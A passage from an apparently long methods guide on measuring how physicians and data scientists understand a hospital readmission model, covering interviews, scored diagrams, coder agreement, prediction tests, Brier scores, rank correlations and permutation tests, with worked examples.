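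Matching answers from one person are weaker evidence, because she may just think the model is accurate. The pattern across several people is more informative. Questions on which the model and medical opinion probably differ, such as those about the ward code, are also more informative.

Asking the two questions one after the other may alert people to the distinction, or make them feel that their answers ought to match. It is better to put all the questions about patients in one block and all those about the model in another, and to have half of each group start with the patient block and half with the model block. Data scientists should answer both blocks too, because they may assume that the model has learned whatever they think is true of patients.

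### From interviews to a questionnaire

Risk researchers faced a similar problem in finding out what the public believed about hazards. In their 2002 book *Risk Communication*, Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman describe a procedure that starts with a diagram of experts' understanding, whose arrows show what affects what. Researchers then hold open-ended interviews with a few people and compare their answers with the diagram, noting links that people miss or get wrong and ideas that aren't in the diagram. They use these findings to write a questionnaire for a larger sample, which measures how common each belief is and helps them decide what to tell the public.

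One of their subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Some people thought it contaminated a house permanently, which would make repairs pointless. Radon actually decays within days, so its level falls once less of it gets in. An expert who wrote a questionnaire directly from the diagram might not have thought to ask about permanent contamination.

Interviews can reveal that a belief exists, but researchers need the questionnaire to measure how much more common it is among physicians than among data scientists. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a representative set of 10 to 12 people is enough for elicitation tasks. If one physician in five believes that the readmission model detects infections, the chance that at least one of 12 interviewees holds this belief is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. But if three of the 12 mention it, the true share among physicians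 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

The procedure needs one change for machine learning. Experts could draw the standard diagram for radon because scientists had established how radon behaves. For the readmission model, the standard diagram should come from the reference account, and researchers should interview the data scientists in the same way as the physicians. The questionnaire should include beliefs from both sets of interviews, because items drawn only from the data scientists could miss a false belief that is widespread among physicians.

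### Scoring rules and diagrams

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, made an early proposal for scoring such beliefs. A person's mental model can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or connect the right things in the wrong way. They argue that counting correct predictions is not enough, because researchers cannot tell from a wrong prediction which of these faults caused it.

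In the proposed test, participants look at patient profiles and a mock AI's classifications of them. The researchers write the mock AI's rules, so they know the right answers and can plant problems. After a set number of cases, participants reconstruct the rules by choosing conditions from a list. For example, someone might choose "blood glucose is above a certain level" and "the patient is tired", and say that the combination makes a diagnosis of diabetes more likely. The researchers count the correct elements, missing elements and correct relations.

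Schrills and Franke reported no data, so it is unclear how well people cope with the task. The list of conditions also gives participants hints that an open interview avoids. The three kinds of fault are still a useful guide for scoring a free drawing. Suppose the reference diagram of the readmission model has eight links, and a physician draws six.

| Link | Reference diagram | Physician's diagram |
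|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions → score | Yes | Yes |
| Creatinine → score | Yes | Yes |
| Score → flag | Yes | Yes |
| Ward code → score | Yes | No |
| Age → score | Yes | No |
| White-cell count → score | Yes | No |
| Prior admissions → size of creatinine's effect | Yes | No |
| Missing creatinine reading → typical value filled in | Yes | No |
| Infection → score | No | Yes |
| Current drugs → score | No | Yes |
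| Kidney diagnosis → score | No | Yes |

Three of her six links are correct, which gives her precision, and they cover three of the eight true links, which gives her recall. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

precision = 3/6 = 0.50

recall = 3/8 = 0.375

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.375 / 0.875 ≈ 0.43

Researchers should report precision and recall as well as F1, because false links and missing links need different corrections. This physician needs to learn that the model takes only five inputs, which would remove her three false links. A colleague who drew only her three correct links would have the same recall but a precision of 1, and would need to learn about the links missing from the drawing.

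Hoffman and colleagues suggest a similar measure. They break explanations down into concepts, relations and propositions, and calculate what percentage of those in the user's explanation also appear in an expert's. They say this percentage can suggest how complete the user's mental model is, but their wording describes a form of precision. In their example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. A user who stated one of those six propositions and nothing else would score 100%. Measuring completeness requires dividing by the number in the expert's explanation, which gives this user a recall of 1/6 for propositions.

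F1 depends on the task as well as the person. If the physician had instead received a list of 16 links, half of them true, and ticked eight at random, she could expect to get four right. Her precision, recall and F1 would each be about 0.50, which is better than the 0.43 she got by drawing what she believed. Scores from checklists and free drawings are therefore not comparable, even for the same person.

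The score also depends on how strictly someone marks the drawing. A lenient marker might accept "infection" as the physician's word for white-cell count. The physician would then have four correct links, and her F1 would rise from 0.43 to 0.57. Strict marking seems better here, because a physician who thinks the model detects infections will misjudge its scores for patients on steroids. Whichever rule the researchers choose, they should write it down before they see any diagrams and apply it to both groups.

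### Checking the coders

Interview transcripts need even more judgement. A coder, who sorts statements into categories, must first decide whether a statement such as "the kidneys are what worries me" is about the model at all. Two coders should do this independently, without knowing which group the speaker belongs to if that can be hidden in the transcript. Ideally, one would have a background in medicine and the other in machine learning, since each may interpret their own colleagues more generously.

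Suppose the coders agree on 85% of statements. This sounds high, but they would often agree by chance. If each of them puts about 72% of statements in the "not about the model" category, they would both choose it for about 52% of statements even if they labelled at random, and would both choose the other category for about 8%. That makes 60% in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

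The coders achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance. Under a widely used convention, this counts as "substantial" agreement, but they still disagree on 15% of statements. If the gap between the groups is small, the way coders settle those disagreements could create or remove it.

Kappa is therefore worth calculating separately for each group. Data scientists may describe the model in precise terms that are easy to code, while physicians may switch between talking about the patient and the score. An overall kappa of 0.625 could then hide much lower agreement on the physicians' statements, and part of the apparent gap between the groups would come from the coding.

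### Why self-ratings cannot replace these measures

Asking people how well they understand the model is much quicker than drawing out and scoring their beliefs. Hoffman and colleagues provide a scale for rating satisfaction with an explanation, with items such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete," but they warn that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because the difference between them shows overconfidence and underconfidence.

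Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used the satisfaction scale alongside tests of what people could do. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of saliency map for an image classifier. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of a picture, guided backpropagation highlights mostly edges, and LIME marks separate sections. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures from one category with their maps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about that category, then judged whether it would be right about each of six further pictures. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust. The analyses cover 166 people, although the exclusions the paper describes would leave 168.

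| Average result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimating the classifier's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups, and made significantly fewer wrong judgements about individual pictures than people with LIME. A company choosing between the maps by satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer Grad-CAM, which helped most. The differences in performance were small, however, and a larger study might find small differences in satisfaction too.

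After reading the instructions and trying two examples, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier. Participants then got 37% to 40% of the single pictures wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The question was about using the maps, not about understanding this particular classifier, so it is not a direct self-rating of a mental model, but the result still shows that people's confidence can be a poor guide to how well they perform.

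Self-ratings are even less reliable for comparing professions. If data scientists rated their understanding of the readmission model 4.5 out of 5 and physicians rated theirs 3, the difference might reflect what each group knows, how readily each claims to know things, or what each thinks "understanding" involves. A data scientist may think it means knowing the algorithm, while a physician may think it means knowing the reasons for a particular score. The ratings also wouldn't show whether the two groups hold the same beliefs about creatinine.

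### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers may be tempted to have a language model answer for them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five earlier studies of explanations. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by changing its training data. Each used one of three displays, which described the data, the model, or both. The language models attempted a similar task, and Kenny and colleagues checked whether the displays ranked in the same order of usefulness as they had for people.

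A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. Across the five studies, the average was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for the weakest language model to 0.88 for the best. The average was 0.57 in the study of healthcare professionals, the only one of the five that the paper describes as using specialists. Two of the 14 models had a correlation of −0.5 in that study.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, and three of those correlate positively with any given order, so a language model that ranked at random would have an even chance of a positive result in each of these studies.

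A language model can rank two groups correctly and still get the size of the gap between them wrong. Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because a language model's errors partly cancel when they are similar for every type of explanation. Suppose real physicians say that the score rises by 10 points when creatinine goes from 1 to 3, and real data scientists say it rises by 2. If a language model answers 7 when playing a physician and 4 when playing a data scientist, it gets the order right but shrinks the gap from 8 points to 3.

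The study did not test whether language models can reproduce people's beliefs about a particular model, and there is reason to doubt that they can. A language model was probably trained on a great deal of text about kidneys and readmission, but on nothing about how this hospital's physicians see this hospital's model. Its imitation of a physician would presumably rely on medical knowledge, which would look like projection whether or not real physicians project. Running it many times would not fix this. Kenny and colleagues point out that variation between a language model's answers does not show that it has reproduced the differences between people.

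They expect such tests to complement research with people, not replace it. In a study of the gap between domain experts and AI experts, a language model may be most useful before the first interview. Researchers could ask it for different ways to read each question, then rewrite any question that could be about either the patient or the score.

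## Testing beliefs by asking people to predict the model

A prediction test scores people's guesses about the model's outputs. Unlike interviews and diagrams, it doesn't require people to put their beliefs into words or coders to interpret those words correctly. Physicians and data scientists can take the same test.

### Running the test

The researchers choose patients whose scores no participant has seen, and show each participant what a real reviewer would see. For the readmission model, this means the five inputs, plus an attribution chart if the hospital provides one. If reviewers normally read the discharge notes, participants should get them too, even though the model does not use them.

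For each patient, participants answer two questions:

- "Would you flag this patient as likely to return within 30 days?"
- "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the model flags this patient?"

People give their own judgement before they predict the model, so that thinking about the model doesn't influence their answer. Asking the two questions in separate blocks is safer, as with the paired interview questions about creatinine.

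Participants then predict what happens after a stated change: "The model flagged this patient. If the ward code changed from 12 to 7 and nothing else changed, how likely is it that the model would still flag the patient?" *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's names for the two tasks. Forward simulation is predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. Counterfactual simulation is predicting the output for an altered input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. Because counterfactual simulation reveals some of the model's outputs, participants should finish all the forward predictions first. Researchers who want to know what participants already believed should also give them no feedback during the test.

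### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if it does not. A physician who predicts a 90% chance that the model will flag the patient scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does. Researchers average the scores over all the cases, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

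The squaring gives people a reason to report what they really think. If a physician believes the probability is q but states p, the score she should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She controls only the first term, which is zero when she states her real belief. If she is 70% sure, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Without the squaring, exaggerating would lower her expected penalty, from 0.42 for saying 70% to 0.30 for saying 100%.

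An average score also needs a baseline. If the model flags 20% of the test patients, someone who knows only that figure and answers 20% for every patient scores 0.16. A physician who averages 0.15 has therefore shown almost no knowledge of which patients the model flags.

### Telling knowledge from projection

People can also predict well by projection, which means assuming the model will judge as they do, without knowing anything about it. Suppose two physicians predict whether the model will flag each of 40 patients, and each physician's own judgement matches the model's on 30 of them. The first always predicts that the model will agree with her, so she gets 30 right. The second sometimes predicts that the model will disagree with her.

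| | Physician who only projects | Second physician |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model matches her own judgement (30 cases) | 30 | 28 |
| Correct when the model departs from it (10 cases) | 0 | 5 |
| Total correct | 30 of 40 (75%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| Share of departures she recognises | 0 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 2/30 ≈ 0.07 |
| Difference between the last two rows | 0 | 0.43 |

The first physician would have scored 75% even if she had never heard of this model. The second scored only 7.5 percentage points higher, but she recognised half of the model's departures from her own judgement. She also predicted a departure in 7% of the cases where the model agreed with her. Subtracting this false-alarm rate from the share of departures she recognised matters because she could recognise every departure by always predicting one. After the subtraction, that strategy scores zero, and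 predicting departures at random scores about zero.

The second physician's 50% is based on only ten departures, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Researchers could include more cases on which physicians in a pilot study disagreed with the model. The departures will still differ between participants, because their own judgements differ.

The correction is especially important when comparing professions. If a data scientist's own judgement matched the model on only 24 of the 40 patients, he would score 60% by projecting. Physicians would then seem to know the model better than data scientists, even if neither group knew anything about it.

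Researchers who did not record participants' own judgements can still look for signs of projection. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people predicted an image classifier's answers better when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. This pattern could come from projection or from trust in the classifier.

### Radiologists predicting a classifier

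In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked seven radiology residents, with one to ten years of experience, and one medical student to predict the answers of AlbuNet, a neural network that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. They also recorded the participants' own diagnoses. AlbuNet estimates the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, then classifies the whole image by how many pixels have a high probability.

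Each participant saw eight X-rays, and AlbuNet was wrong about four of them, with two false alarms and two misses. For each one, participants first rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that a pneumothorax was present. They then studied four other X-rays that AlbuNet had classified: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. Finally, they saw the original X-ray with AlbuNet's saliency map, predicted AlbuNet's classification on a scale from 0 to 100, and learned whether they were right.

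The researchers chose the four examples by a method they call Bayesian Teaching. They drew 10,000 random sets of four, refitted the classifier's final step to each set alone, and used a set for which the refitted classifier was almost certain to give the same answer as AlbuNet.

Participants predicted six of AlbuNet's eight answers correctly on average, with a range of five to seven. A participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that AlbuNet would give the same diagnoses would have predicted only four. But a participant who made two of the same mistakes as AlbuNet, and no others, would have predicted six by making that assumption. Participants did share some of AlbuNet's mistakes. In two later rounds, they saw its answers and decided whether to certify it for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases it got right and 25 of the 64 it got wrong, and in 16 of those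 25 they said they agreed with its answer.

Folke and colleagues therefore tested whether AlbuNet's answer helped to account for participants' predictions once their own diagnoses were taken into account. They fitted three statistical models to the predictions. One used only each participant's own diagnosis and general tendency to give high or low ratings. Another added AlbuNet's actual answer, and it fitted the predictions clearly better. The last also let the effect of a participant's diagnosis depend on AlbuNet's answer, which improved the fit only marginally. Its estimates were roughly

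predicted rating = a + A × (12.47 + 0.37 × D)

D is the participant's own rating, A is 1 if AlbuNet found a pneumothorax and 0 if it did not, and a is the participant's starting point. When participants rated an X-ray 50 themselves, their predictions were about 31 points higher if AlbuNet had found a pneumothorax than if it had not. Projection alone would not produce this difference. The evidence is weaker for X-rays that participants were certain were clear, where the difference was 12.47 points with a 95% interval from −2.38 to 27.22, which includes zero.

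The formula separates X-rays by AlbuNet's answer, not by whether that answer was correct. The paper nonetheless interprets the estimates as showing that participants relied on their own diagnoses when AlbuNet was right but not when it was wrong.

The design also made the task easier than predicting from the X-ray alone. AlbuNet's saliency map is a picture of the pixel probabilities from which it calculates its answer, so a participant could often have read the answer from a large bright patch. The results suggest that participants could predict AlbuNet when they had the map. But the prediction round had no condition without explanations, so the study can't show how much the map helped or whether participants could have predicted AlbuNet without it. With eight participants and 64 predictions, the study is best seen as a demonstration of the method.

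### Giving credit for near misses

Marking answers right or wrong is less informative when a model has many possible outputs. Suppose participants have to name the patient with the highest readmission score on a ward of 30, and that patient's score is 71%. One participant names a patient who scored 70%, and another names a patient who scored 22%. Both answers would be marked wrong, even though the first was much closer.

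Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, proposed measures that give partial credit. Their laboratory study had 86 participants predict which of 36 squares a game-playing program would take next, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of being right. In tasks like this, nearly everyone may get the hard predictions wrong, and two groups can look the same when one is consistently closer. Their "loss in value" is

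loss in value = value of the program's choice − value of the predicted choice

Both values are the program's own estimates. On the ward, the first participant's loss is 1 percentage point and the second's is 49. A related measure, loss in rank, is how many places down the program's list the predicted choice appears.

In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues applied the measure to 69 people without a background in AI, who made 17 predictions about a program that plays an expanded version of tic-tac-toe. Thirty-four saw the original explanations of its moves and 35 saw a revised version. The two groups differed visibly on only one prediction with right-or-wrong scoring, but on six with loss in value.

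The revised explanations included a list of the program's five best options for its previous move. In three of the six predictions, the game was still going in the same direction, so one of those five was usually a good guess. In the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list chose from it too often. The six differences were found by looking at charts, so they are leads to follow up more than established effects.

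Loss in value measures how bad a wrong prediction is by the model's estimates, which may have little to do with how bad it is in the real world. For example, the patient with the 70% score might be perfectly well, but naming him would still produce a loss of only 1 point because the model rated him almost as highly as its first choice.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Some studies ask people to judge how often a system succeeds, or where it fails, rather than predict its outputs. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another person or an AI system had got right.

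The researchers analysed these estimates with item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance of a correct answer is about 73%, and if it exceeds it by 2, about 88%. An ordinary analysis estimates ability and difficulty from a test-taker's answers. Kelly and colleagues instead used people's estimates of themselves and others to infer how able those people thought the AI was and how difficult they thought the questions were for it. This method can distinguish someone who thinks an AI is generally good from someone who thinks it is good at one subject.

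Workers who received no feedback expected the AI to answer 3.0 more questions correctly than they would, on average, and another person to answer 0.8 more. People also expected the AI's performance to vary less between subjects. Workers who received feedback made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. By the end, they still expected the high-accuracy AI to answer about 0.6 more questions correctly than the high-accuracy person, although the researchers had matched the two for accuracy.

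A similar study of the readmission model could ask physicians and data scientists to estimate how many of 12 kidney patients and how many of 12 surgical patients it classifies correctly. Their answers would show whether the two groups expect the model to fail on the same kinds of patients, but not how they think it uses creatinine.

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 45 people to find harmful errors in translations from spoken French into English. A separate program used each translated passage to answer a question. Participants could select sentences for professional retranslation, but lost points for each one. In a passage of four sentences with one harmful error, selecting only that sentence earned 9 points, selecting it and one other earned 6, and missing it lost 6. The researchers measured regret,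 which is the best possible reward minus the reward obtained. Here, the unnecessary selection gives a regret of 3 and the missed error a regret of 15.

Over 16 passages, regret fell among people with fluent or intermediate French and rose among those with basic French. Participants learned most easily to notice incomplete or unnatural English. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic, although the system translated passages about sport less well than passages about science.

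The study also compared two kinds of help, with 15 people in each condition:

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted translation errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People who saw highlighted errors tended to send every highlighted sentence for retranslation, which raised accuracy but lost them too many points. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts helped people understand the system better. But the benefit came mainly from people with intermediate French, of whom only six saw transcripts and five had no help. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts than without.

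The participants could hear the French and read the translation before choosing, so a fluent speaker could spot a mistranslation without knowing where the system tends to fail. As with projection, people can score well because they know the subject, even if they don't know the model. In a stricter test, people would hear only the French and predict whether the translation will contain a harmful error.

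### Predicting from a language model's explanation

A language model's written explanation should help people predict how the model will answer similar questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says starfish do not swim, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about starfish is correct.

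Earlier researchers had tested explanations this way with yes-or-no questions. Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions, where nobody could predict the exact wording. They used a language model to break each explanation into separate points and write new inputs to which those points should apply. They then calculated

precision = points of the explanation that appear in the new output / all points in the explanation

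generality = 1 − average similarity between the new inputs

If an explanation lists four things that a summary should include (the key event, its cause, its outcome and a quotation) and the summary of a new article includes three of them, precision is 0.75. Generality is higher when the explanation applies to very different inputs.

| Task | When the model wrote its explanation | Precision | Generality |
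|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Before the answer | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summary | After the answer | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestion | Before the answer | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestion | After the answer | 0.59 | 0.26 |

These results are for GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have replaced. They suggest that someone who relied on its medical explanations would often expect advice it did not give. The procedure caused part of the problem, because the language model broke up only 57% of the medical explanations correctly. Some changes in advice may also have been sensible. For example, a model might recommend a gentler warm-up to someone with chest pain during exercise, but recommend stopping a high-caffeine supplement if the person mentions taking one.

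Student annotators in this study marked whether each point appeared in the new input and output. Nobody predicted an output, so the scores describe what a reader who took the explanation literally would get right. Real readers might ignore the explanation or rely on their own medical knowledge. Language models that stand in for human readers can also rely on their own knowledge, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanations. A high score from such a model may therefore be weak evidence that an explanation would help a physician.

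### Which algorithms people can predict

A complicated model can still be predictable. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted without feedback which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

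The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's concept was available (it comes to mind easily), compact (people can think of it as one idea), and aligned (people and the algorithm apply it in the same way). Average accuracy was 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, compared with 50% for guessing.

People could predict a deep-learning model that ranked posts by how toxic they were, because they recognised toxicity and their judgements of it largely matched the model's. They did much worse with an algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, because few people thought of commas. The researchers decided which algorithms met each condition, and some were deliberately artificial. They also used pairs of posts from near the top and bottom of each ranking, and people would probably do worse on pairs closer together.

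Popowski and colleagues note that these conditions depend on the audience, since a physician, for example, may see a group of symptoms as one disorder where a layperson sees a list. In the readmission model, creatinine could likewise come to mind more easily for physicians, and the ward code for data scientists.

### Good predictions from a wrong account

Participants in the same study also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Those whose description completely matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly. But 8% of all participants predicted 80% or more correctly even though their description matched weakly or not at all.

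They succeeded because their rule happened to give similar answers to the algorithm's. For the test posts, ranking by likes gave the same order as ranking by replies, retweets or views, so someone who believed in the wrong one could score just as well. One participant put the shorter post first and scored 87%, although her algorithm took likes, subtracted twenty times the retweets and divided by views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, but their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

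A prediction test can miss a false belief in the same way. Suppose a physician mistakenly thinks the readmission model detects infections. Suppose also that reviewers can see from the notes which patients take steroids. If only one of the 40 test patients has a high white-cell count because of steroids, her belief can make her get at most one answer wrong. If ten do, she could get ten wrong. Her belief is the same in both tests, but her score could differ by more than 20 percentage points.

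Researchers therefore need to choose some cases on which competing beliefs lead to different predictions. They can test whether people think the model detects infections by using pairs of patients with identical inputs, one with an infection and one taking steroids. They can test whether people think it uses kidney function or age by changing creatinine while keeping age the same. The interviews reveal which mistaken beliefs the cases should expose.

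Selected cases give a poor estimate of how well people would predict the model in everyday use. In the radiology study, AlbuNet was wrong about half of the X-rays in the test, although its overall accuracy was about 90%. The hospital could use a random sample of its patients to estimate everyday performance and a separate set of selected cases to look for particular mistakes. It should report the two results separately, because an average would depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers included.

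## Computing the gap between the groups

Suppose the hospital asks its physicians and data scientists to rank the readmission model's five inputs by how much the model relies on them. The reference order comes from the earlier test in which the data scientists shuffled one input at a time. In these invented results, rank 1 is the most important input.

| Input | Reference | Physicians | Data scientists |
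|---|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ward code | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Age | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Creatinine | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| White-cell count | 5 | 3 | 5 |

### Three rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of inputs, and d is the difference between an input's ranks in the two orders. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With five inputs, n(n² − 1) is 120.

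| Comparison | Squared differences, in the order of the table above | Sum | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with data scientists | 9, 1, 0, 4, 4 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Physicians with reference | 9, 9, 1, 9, 4 | 32 | −0.6 |
| Data scientists with reference | 0, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.7 |

The gap between the groups is wide, since a correlation of 0.1 means the two groups' rankings have almost nothing in common. The other two correlations show that the physicians' error is much larger than the data scientists'.

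Both groups underrate the ward code, but comparing them with each other hides this. The model relies on the ward code second most, after prior admissions, yet the physicians rank it last and the data scientists fourth. Because these ranks are only one place apart, the ward code contributes just 1 of the 18 points in the first row. Prior admissions contributes 9, although the data scientists already rank it correctly. A hospital meeting about the inputs on which the groups differ most would cover prior admissions, creatinine and white-cell count, and both groups would still underrate the ward code afterward.

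The correlations are also imprecise. Five inputs can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those correlate with the reference at 0.7 or more, so someone who ranked the inputs at random would do at least as well as the data scientists about 12% of the time. The reference order is uncertain too, because the AUC drops for creatinine and white-cell count were only 0.01 apart. If those two inputs swapped places, the data scientists would still be closer to the reference, but their correlation would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and the physicians' from −0.6 to −0.8.

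### Comparing person with person

A group's order usually comes from averaging its members' ranks, but the average may not match any member's order. If four physicians ranked five inputs in one order and four ranked them in reverse, every input would have an average rank of 3, and the group would appear to have no opinion even though its members held two opposite ones.

Suppose the orders above came from three physicians and three data scientists, who gave these ranks:

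| Person | Prior admissions | Ward code | Age | Creatinine | White-cell count | ρ with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Physician 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Physician 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Data scientist 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Data scientist 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Data scientist 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |

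Data scientist 2's ranking matches the reference order exactly, while data scientist 3 ranks the ward code last, as two of the physicians do. A trainer who saw only the group order would try to correct a mistake that data scientist 2 had not made.

The alternative is to calculate the correlation for every pair of people and sort the pairs by group. The three pairs of physicians correlate at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, for an average of 0.77. The three pairs of data scientists correlate at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, for an average of 0.57. The nine pairs of a physician and a data scientist range from −0.8 to 0.5, with an average of −0.12. The hospital can then calculate

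separation = average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups

The first term, 0.67, is the mean of the two groups' averages, so that a larger group doesn't count for more. The separation is 0.67 − (−0.12) = 0.79. It would be close to zero if profession had nothing to do with how people ranked the inputs.

A low within-group average also shows that a group is divided. The eight physicians with two opposite orders would have an average similarity of −0.14, compared with 0.77 for the physicians here. Profession doesn't fully predict what each person thinks. For example, data scientist 3 is more similar to physician 1 (0.5) and physician 2 (0.4) than to data scientist 2 (0.2).

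The same calculation works with any measure of how similar two people's answers are, such as the share of links their diagrams have in common or the correlation between the probabilities they gave in a prediction test.

### Could the separation be chance?

Any six people will disagree somewhat, so some ways of dividing them into two threes will produce a separation even if profession is irrelevant. A permutation test compares the real division with all the others:

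1. Calculate the separation with everyone's real job label.
2. Keep each person's ranking as it is, but reassign the labels, still using three "physician" labels and three "data scientist" labels.
3. Calculate the separation again.
4. Repeat this for every possible assignment of the labels, including the real one. If there are too many, use a large random sample.
5. Divide the number of assignments with a separation at least as large as the real one by the total number. This is the p-value.

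A small p-value means that a separation this large would be rare if the labels were interchangeable.

There are 20 ways to assign three labels of each kind to six people. Swapping all the labels, so that every physician becomes a data scientist and vice versa, leaves the separation unchanged. The 20 assignments come in pairs with equal results, so the p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 0.10. This test therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however different the groups are. In the example, the real division gives a separation of 0.79 and the next best gives only 0.12, but the p-value is still 0.10.

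With unequal groups, swapping all the labels would change the group sizes, so it isn't one of the possible assignments. The table gives the lower limit for several group sizes.

| Data scientists | Physicians | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 8 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 8 | 165 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | 0.002 |

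Few models have many developers, and the Zurich focus group included only three. A hospital with four data scientists can still recruit more physicians. With eight physicians, the real division has to be among the 24 highest of the 495 possible divisions for the p-value to fall below 0.05. But adding physicians doesn't provide more information about the data scientists. With two data scientists and eight physicians, the smallest possible p-value is 0.022, but the estimate of how much data scientists agree with each other comes from a single pair.

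One person can also have a large influence on the result. If the hospital left out data scientist 2, the average similarity between the groups would rise from −0.12 to 0.15, so part of the gap comes from one data scientist being completely right about the order. With groups this small, it makes sense to repeat the calculation leaving out each person in turn.

The test treats everyone's answers as independent. If four data scientists had agreed on their answers beforehand, the test would count one opinion as four. A difference in variance between the groups can also distort the p-value, especially when the groups differ in size. And if the four data scientists are the whole development team, the result may describe that team well but is weak evidence about data scientists elsewhere.

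### Does each group share one set of answers?

A low average similarity within a group could mean that its members hold different beliefs, or that most of them are guessing. Cultural consensus analysis can help distinguish the two. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists, who often question people about their culture without knowing the right answers themselves. The method assumes that the same answers are correct for everyone, that people answer independently, and that any given person is equally likely to know the answer to each question.

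That chance is the person's "competence", D. People who don't know an answer guess among the L options. Two people then give the same answer with probability

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

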